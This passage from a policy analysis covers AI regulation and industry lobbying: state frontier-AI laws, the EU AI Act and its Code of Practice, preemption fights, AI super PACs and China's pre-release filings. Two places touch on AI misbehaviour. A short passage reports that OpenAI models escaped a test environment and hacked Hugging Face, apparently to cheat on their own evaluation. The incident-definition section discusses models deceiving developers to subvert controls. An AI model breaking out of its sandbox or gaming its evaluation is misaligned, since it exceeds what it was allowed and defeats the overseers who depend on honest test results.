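Even before he negotiated with anyone, Wiener had good reason to drop most of these duties, since Governor Newsom had just vetoed a bill that contained them. The audit is more interesting because it survived until the last weeks. A group of experts Newsom appointed after the veto favoured outside verification, so their advice doesn't explain the cut. Trade groups had opposed the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it only after the audit was removed. But Anthropic supported outside testing in general, and it is unclear who, if anyone, persuaded Wiener to drop the audit. He may simply have decided that a duty starting in 2030 was not worth risking another veto.

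In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to equivalent federal or European arrangements. The final law contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept a federal standard for reporting safety incidents. The letter may not have influenced that provision.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. One of its authors was Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman and former software engineer. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. (New York governors often bargain in this way, and the legislature passes the amendments the following year.)

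The amendments removed the passed version's ban on developers releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law now applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as California's does, whereas the original threshold was based on what a company had spent on training.

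Technology companies and investors had lobbied Hochul for months, and she initially proposed replacing nearly all of the bill's text with California's. The changes moved the bill towards what industry wanted, but Hochul may also have wanted the two states to have similar rules. About a week before she signed, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a bill close to California's existing law was easier to defend.

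The legislators also got some of what they wanted. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and New York created an office to oversee the law. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks like weak capture at most, because industry pressure probably reduced the benefit of the law without eliminating it. Losing the release ban was still a serious setback for independent oversight, because without the ban a developer can publish an alarming safety assessment and release the model anyway.

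### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

Europe's freedom of information rules let people read some of what companies send to officials. In June 2023, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators considered an amendment to add systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It would have covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI argued against the amendment and said of an earlier model, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left the amendment out and gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, lighter set of duties.

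OpenAI got the outcome it had asked for, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for something similar, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered. The amendment was also rather clumsy, since it could have put a tool for drafting birthday messages in the same category as one that decides who gets a mortgage. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so the Parliament's version regulated OpenAI more than that proposal would have. OpenAI seems to have helped defeat one strict rule, but the same process added several others.

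### The campaign for preemption

Companies that fail to block a state law can try to have Congress override it. Federal law displaces state law on the same subject if Congress intends it to, which lawyers call preemption. The companies mainly argue that complying with 50 different sets of rules would slow them down and help China.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's large tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had urged the Senate to keep it. Dario Amodei opposed it in The New York Times as too blunt. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts.

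Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would preempt them. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so the order works mainly through the threat of lawsuits and lost funding, which could still discourage state legislators from proposing bills.

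In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the next proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. In exchange, federal rules would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, and to undergo outside audits twice a year.

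The draft would have displaced existing state laws as well as new ones, though people often call it a freeze on new laws. Trahan's office listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. Her office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing state laws and preempting them.

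Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it turned a minimum standard into a maximum. Carson isn't a disinterested critic, since he also co-founded Public First, a political network with backing from Anthropic. Labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors put the audits and transparency reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

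The moratorium would have prevented states from acting and provided no substitute. A year later, preemption came with audits. Companies can reasonably claim to have kept preemption under consideration, but its supporters have had to offer more oversight in exchange.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main terms:

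- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.
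- An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
- Federal law would override some state AI laws.

The reporting duty would improve on METR's present position, because a developer could not stop an evaluator from warning the government. But the threshold for acting on the warning is high. If a model made a biological attack much more likely over the next few years but not imminent, officials would have to let the company release it.

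Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. No federal law requires approval for a release, but officials did make Anthropic suspend a model earlier in 2026. A law that listed the only grounds for blocking a model might prevent them from doing so again.

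Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal government work, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language at policymakers' request. He said that Anthropic had shared it with only a few offices, that it left out some things the company would like in law, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas about slowing AI development were not ready to include. Anthropic also admitted that the passage on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

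Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company need not ask for its ideal law, but considers Anthropic's draft bill worse than a compromise he would accept. He also worries that it could become the template for later negotiations. Both concerns seem right. Other companies will push for less than Anthropic asks for, so if the most safety-minded developer opens with a modest request, the final law will probably be even weaker.

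The draft is evidence of what Anthropic tried to obtain. It hasn't become law, and Anthropic changed part of it in response to the backlash, so in this case the critics had more visible influence than the lobbyists.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Companies and their investors have also tried to influence who gets elected to legislatures, mostly through super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

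The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. GZERO Media reports that the network raised $125 million in total and that its backers also include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir.

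Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. Amodei gave it $1 million of his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First that opposes freezing state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's money on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for policy work can free other donors' money for them.

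AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites. Headlines often gave $250 million, but that includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, which has its own committees and demands. Neither figure includes Elon Musk's spending or state elections, for which Meta set up separate super PACs. Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026) quotes a Wired report that Musk almost single-handedly funded the Republicans' midterm campaign, which had much wider aims than AI policy.

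### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him in the Democratic primary, 42 per cent of their total spending on primaries. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against, because it includes other groups that favour AI safety.

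Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, in June. Leading the Future's opposition may not explain the result, since Bores's supporters had spent more than twice as much as his AI opponents. Lasher had been the favourite and benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to take no cues from either company. The day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known.

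The network may have cared less about this seat than about other politicians watching the race. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. A legislator who writes an AI bill without the industry's input can expect expensive attacks but, given Public First's spending, can also expect help. If the network's strategy works, legislators will not introduce some bills, so election results are a poor measure of its success.

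### November's results

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge calculated. They still lost most of the close races they entered. The table gives some of the larger sums, counting only AI money and leaving out crypto:

| Race | AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
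| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
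| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her in November | Buckhout lost |

Most of these figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which gives a slightly lower total for South Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger regulation. The outcome in Colorado was good for Public First but probably not for Leading the Future.

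Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most of the candidates whom AI groups supported in these close races were Republicans. Many of them would probably have lost even without the industry's money, so their defeats don't show that AI money repels voters. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, so it can try again.

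### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can make its record look impressive by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Suppose it spends $100,000 on each of 45 candidates in safe seats and $2 million on each of five candidates in close races. If the 45 win and the five lose, it can advertise a success rate of 90 per cent, even though $10 million of its $14.5 million, or 69 per cent, went to supporting losing candidates.

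The money it spent on winners may have had very little effect too. If each donation raised a safe candidate's chance of winning from 98 to 98.2 per cent, 45 donations would add an average of 0.09 seats. A useful measure of influence would compare each result with what would have happened without the money, which nobody can observe directly.

Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network, told a newsletter that about 92 per cent of the candidates it supported had won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake and spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats, so any win rate it publishes warrants the same suspicion.

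Donations to safe candidates can still buy influence. A committee chairman who didn't need the money may remember who sent it and take a lobbyist's call when a bill reaches the committee. Detecting this influence would require following the winners' votes and amendments over the next two years.

### What voters want

In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57 per cent of American voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules.

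But people can hold an opinion without voting on it. Rogelberg cites research by the polling firm Blue Rose in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. As with the oil quotas Stigler described, this low priority gives lobbyists room to win arguments over details that few voters will hear about, such as the date of an audit.

Fortune (2026) reports that AI and crypto groups ran adverts in the Illinois primaries that mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies, and only occasionally alluded to the groups' industries. A candidate who won with the help of these adverts could hardly claim that voters had endorsed light regulation of AI.

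Data centres are the exception, because people notice when somebody builds one nearby. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures in November, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape several key races. Anger about electricity and land doesn't necessarily lead people to support testing models, but it makes politicians less willing to side with the industry.

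### Why companies ask for regulation

A company that supports a safety law may want safety, a single national rule or an advantage over its rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", which he said was damaging start-ups.

The accusation that Anthropic backs regulation to hold back start-ups doesn't fit the laws it has supported very well. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, so a small start-up has little to comply with. A more plausible version is that Anthropic wants to burden its large rivals. It already published a safety framework and test results, so a law requiring them would require less new work from Anthropic than from xAI, which had struggled to finish its own framework on time. But a company that sincerely wanted its competitors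 to be more careful would support the same law. The motive matters less than usual here, because a good rule benefits the public whatever a company's reason for supporting it.

OpenAI's record fits a desire for uniform rules better than a desire for no rules. It opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and later asked California to accept federal and European standards. It supported the RAISE Act once Hochul had brought it closer to California's law. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's audit law before it passed. Those endorsements are hard to explain if either company wanted no rules.

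A desire for uniform rules is a less convincing explanation for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. A company that only wanted to avoid 50 different sets of rules would have asked for federal rules to replace them, and the moratorium contained none. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon evidently preferred having no state rules to waiting for a good national law.

Anthropic has the strongest claim to sincerity, because it opposed the moratorium and has suffered politically for its views. But its record is mixed. It asked California to weaken SB 1047 before giving the bill lukewarm support, and its own draft of a federal law would make it difficult to stop a release. Supporting SB 53 required little sacrifice. A law that imposed a large recurring expense or could delay a product would be a better test, and a Massachusetts proposal may provide one. It would require big developers to hire independent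 evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, and it has already put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

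## Which binding rules exist, and how far do they trail deployment?

The European Union, China and three American states have passed binding rules for the developers of large generative models. Congress has passed no equivalent.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Interim Measures for generative AI services |
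| Firms covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of services to the public in mainland China |
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for the largest models also testing, security and incident reports | Published safety framework, a report with each release, incident reports within 15 days | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; registration | As in New York | Security assessment and filing before launch; control of content |
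| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate models | None | None | Yearly audit | The regulator reviews each service before launch |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
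| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 | August 2023 |

The American columns mostly follow the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act mainly regulates particular uses of AI. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, along with high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude have no single use, so legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

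Every provider of such a model must document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test it (partly by attacking it), reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include loss of human control, harmful manipulation and threats to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

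A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen during training. No American state requires this. But models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The Code of Practice

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

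For a model with systemic risk, the safety chapter works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and explains which ones it would accept.
2. Before releasing a model, it assesses at least four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, applies safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
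4. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release.
5. It monitors the model in use and reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The developer also has to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. After release, it should give some outside evaluators free access and not retaliate against them for publishing, provided they follow rules such as those on users' data. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and his colleagues proposed.

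The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code. The Act only requires evaluation, which a developer's own staff can do, so Meta, which has not signed the Code, can meet the Act's requirement without outside evaluators. Developers that have signed still choose their own evaluators. The exception for developers that search for qualified evaluators and find none could also become important, because few organisations can do this work and the developers compete with them for staff.

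Following the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated, only a harmonised standard (an official technical standard for meeting the law) creates a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standard for general-purpose models.

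### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order the provider to fix a problem, and impose fines. 高 (2026) sets out these powers article by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office can also have a model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release, but developers don't have to wait for its approval.

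The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. The developer would not select or pay these experts and could not edit what they told the Commission, which could act on their findings. On paper, this is closer to strictly independent oversight than anything METR, UK AISI or CAISI can offer. The main weakness is that the public may never read the results, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

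The office's unit for evaluating models had only 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. Working 44 weeks a year, 36 people could do about 56 such studies annually if they did nothing else. That is enough staff to examine a handful of developers closely, but the unit also has to read every developer's reports and follow up incidents and complaints, and it can't match the salaries that developers offer.

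In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their own evaluation. A bigger staff would not have helped the office in this case. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from "a company blog post", according to 高. He urged the office to use its powers more actively.

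### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a package of amendments to the AI Act. The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, saying the amendments would help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

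The Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, by 16 months to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. Providers whose generators were already on sale got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to synthetic content. The Omnibus added one prohibition, on systems that create child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

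The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them, so frontier developers gained extra time only for any high-risk systems they sell.

The delay had a practical reason. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for the technical standards for high-risk systems, missed a later one in August, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Without the standards, a hospital or bank would have had to guess what the law required. Large European companies had also lobbied for a pause, but the missing standards would probably have forced one anyway.

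In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changed little except the dates. If she is right, companies will face the same burdens in December 2027. The delay will help only if the remaining standards are ready by then, and the standards bodies' record suggests they may not be.

### One template in three states

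The three American laws are very similar. They use the same thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the safety frameworks and release reports that California and New York require as identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as a common model for regulating frontier developers, which is more accurate than "emerging patchwork", the term Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) use in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid them.

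Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a commitment that was previously voluntary. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general sue a developer for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it.

These laws hold a developer to its framework, but the developer decides what the framework contains and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and publicly explained why.

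California and New York require developers to disclose their use of outside checks but don't require the checks themselves. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their release reports must also state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could truthfully report that none were.

New York differs from California mostly in having a dedicated office that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law requires large developers to pay the office's running costs, so they can't withdraw the money when they dislike a decision. They must also register before operating a frontier model in New York, but this is much less than a licence, since the form asks for names, addresses, owners and contacts. The final text no longer requires developers to publish their safety plans before releasing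 models, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, although the shorter release report is still due by then.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in about $128,000 a minute in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of its revenue. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would equal about 11 days of revenue for any company. State fines could add up if a company committed many violations, and the bad publicity might hurt more than the fines. Even so, only the European penalty looks large enough to affect when a company releases a model.

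### What counts as an incident

New York's law defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

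The fourth category excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception. California's definition is the same, and its law was already in force when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year. Nobody died in that attack, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, so it could have counted only under the fourth category. Lawyers could argue about whether escaping a test environment deceived OpenAI and whether the test was of the excluded kind, so California may not have required anybody to report the attack.

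Europe's Code is broader on this point because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt.

Reports to the American regulators stay confidential. California will start publishing combined, anonymous information about incidents in 2027, and New York's office will start in 2028. The public will learn how many incidents there were but not necessarily which companies were responsible.

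### The audit in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, which they must do every year from January 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. However, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid it to take notes or keep copies. These rules protect trade secrets but could make it hard for an auditor to defend a critical finding months later.

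The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed, officials could request access to the report but would still see it with redactions. The enforcer could therefore know less about the developer than the auditor the developer pays.

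The audit also checks only whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means whether it has followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily. An honest audit would still be a big improvement on disclosure alone, because a developer could no longer claim to have done tests that it had skipped.

Two other states are preparing for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. California passed laws in 2026 to develop standards for AI auditors and register them, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on some of these. California will also forbid unregistered people to conduct AI audits, which could keep out incompetent firms but also obstruct researchers if the state defines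 an audit too broadly.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that a company would not put in a report. California forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation or a catastrophic danger, and from using contracts to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has similar rules.

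These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on an unrelated product who sees something alarming would have to rely on general employment law. So would anyone who went to a journalist, as former OpenAI employees did in 2024. New York's act has no whistleblower section, although the state's general law protects workers who report dangers to public safety.

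Europe's general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and the AI Office has a confidential reporting tool. But most frontier developers' staff work in the United States, where European law probably could not stop an employer from firing them for reporting a breach.

### China's filing before release

China acted much faster. Its Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Baidu opened its chatbot to the public two weeks later with the regulator's approval.

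A company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public first assesses it against an official standard. Under the February 2024 version, the company tests the service on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The company submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can test the service itself before passing the file to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

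The Chinese system is stricter in one respect. A Chinese developer can't choose its regulator, pay it to withdraw or launch without its approval, whereas Western companies often test their own models and publish the results on the day of release.

China's regulator answers to the leadership of the Communist Party, so it is not independent of the state. The first test in the standard is whether the service's output respects "core socialist values". The tests concentrate on text and images that the government considers harmful, and much less on whether a model could carry out a cyberattack or escape control. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore pass if its output is politically acceptable. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. If officials ignored a danger because they wanted a national champion to succeed, no independent court or newspaper could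 easily expose them.

The Chinese government softened the rules before they took effect. The April 2023 draft made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data was accurate, but the July version only required them to take effective steps to improve it. Companies had objected to the draft, and the government also wanted the industry to grow, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

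### Counting the months

The simplest way to measure how far the rules trail deployment is to count from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022:

| Event | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|
| China's measures take effect | 8.5 |
| The EU's AI Act enters into force | 20 |
| The AI Act's general-purpose duties apply | 32 |
| California's law takes effect | 37 |
| The Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties | 44 |
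| New York's law takes effect | 49 |
| Illinois's audit duty begins | 61 |

These figures depend heavily on the starting date. The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT was released, but the proposal had no duties for general-purpose models. The count could also start when models became dangerous rather than when the first product was released. In May 2025, Anthropic first released a model with the stronger protections of its third safety level, partly because of the risk of biological weapons. Measured from that release, the European duties for general-purpose models trailed by less than three months, although the power to punish violations came a year after the duties.

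The pace of technical progress makes the delays look worse. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year. Illinois's governor signed the audit law almost 18 months before the audit duty begins. If the trend continued, the models available by then would handle tasks about thirty times as long as when the law was signed.

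This doesn't mean the law will be thirty times less adequate. METR measured mostly software tasks, at a 50 per cent success rate, and longer tasks are not proportionally more dangerous. A duty to test each new model and report the results applies equally well to stronger and weaker models.

Fixed numbers become outdated more easily. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was falling roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would need only about 10^25 in two years, and a developer could build it without passing the American threshold. The biggest companies would remain covered, since they keep increasing their computing, but smaller ones could reach today's dangerous abilities without any duties. (The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation,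 so Europe has less trouble with this.)

A long delay between deployment and regulation is not unusual. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and Congress passed the first comprehensive federal law on car safety in 1966. AI regulation has come much faster, though few people would consider the early history of car safety a good model.

### Users, incidents and staff

The number of people exposed to a product before anyone can act against its maker may be a better measure of lag. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, almost twice the population of the EU. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until ten months later. But the number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because the most dangerous model may be one that only a company's own staff can use.

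Incident counts are a more direct measure of harm. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, up from 149 the year before. Some of this increase probably reflects wider use and more press attention. Each incident also counts equally, whether it involves a deepfake or a death. Incidents per user would be more informative, but companies don't publish the records needed to calculate that rate.

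Regulators need staff to use their new powers. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, nine months after she signed the original act (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would revive something like the shutdown duty in California's vetoed bill.

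In November New York's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), so the state has at least begun to form a staff before the law takes effect. European governments have been slower. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for AI.

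### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to punish them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have prepared during the year before enforcement began.

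No fine under the general-purpose rules has become public, but four months is too short to read much into this. The French regulator imposed the first large fine under Europe's general privacy law, €50 million on Google, almost eight months after the law took effect in May 2018. If the AI Office has opened no investigation by the end of 2027, the lack of fines will be much stronger evidence that the office is too weak or too timid.

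California has had longer to enforce its law, SB 53, but no penalty under it is publicly known. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied breaking its framework, whose wording was ambiguous, so the attorney general may have seen little chance of winning. He may also be investigating privately.

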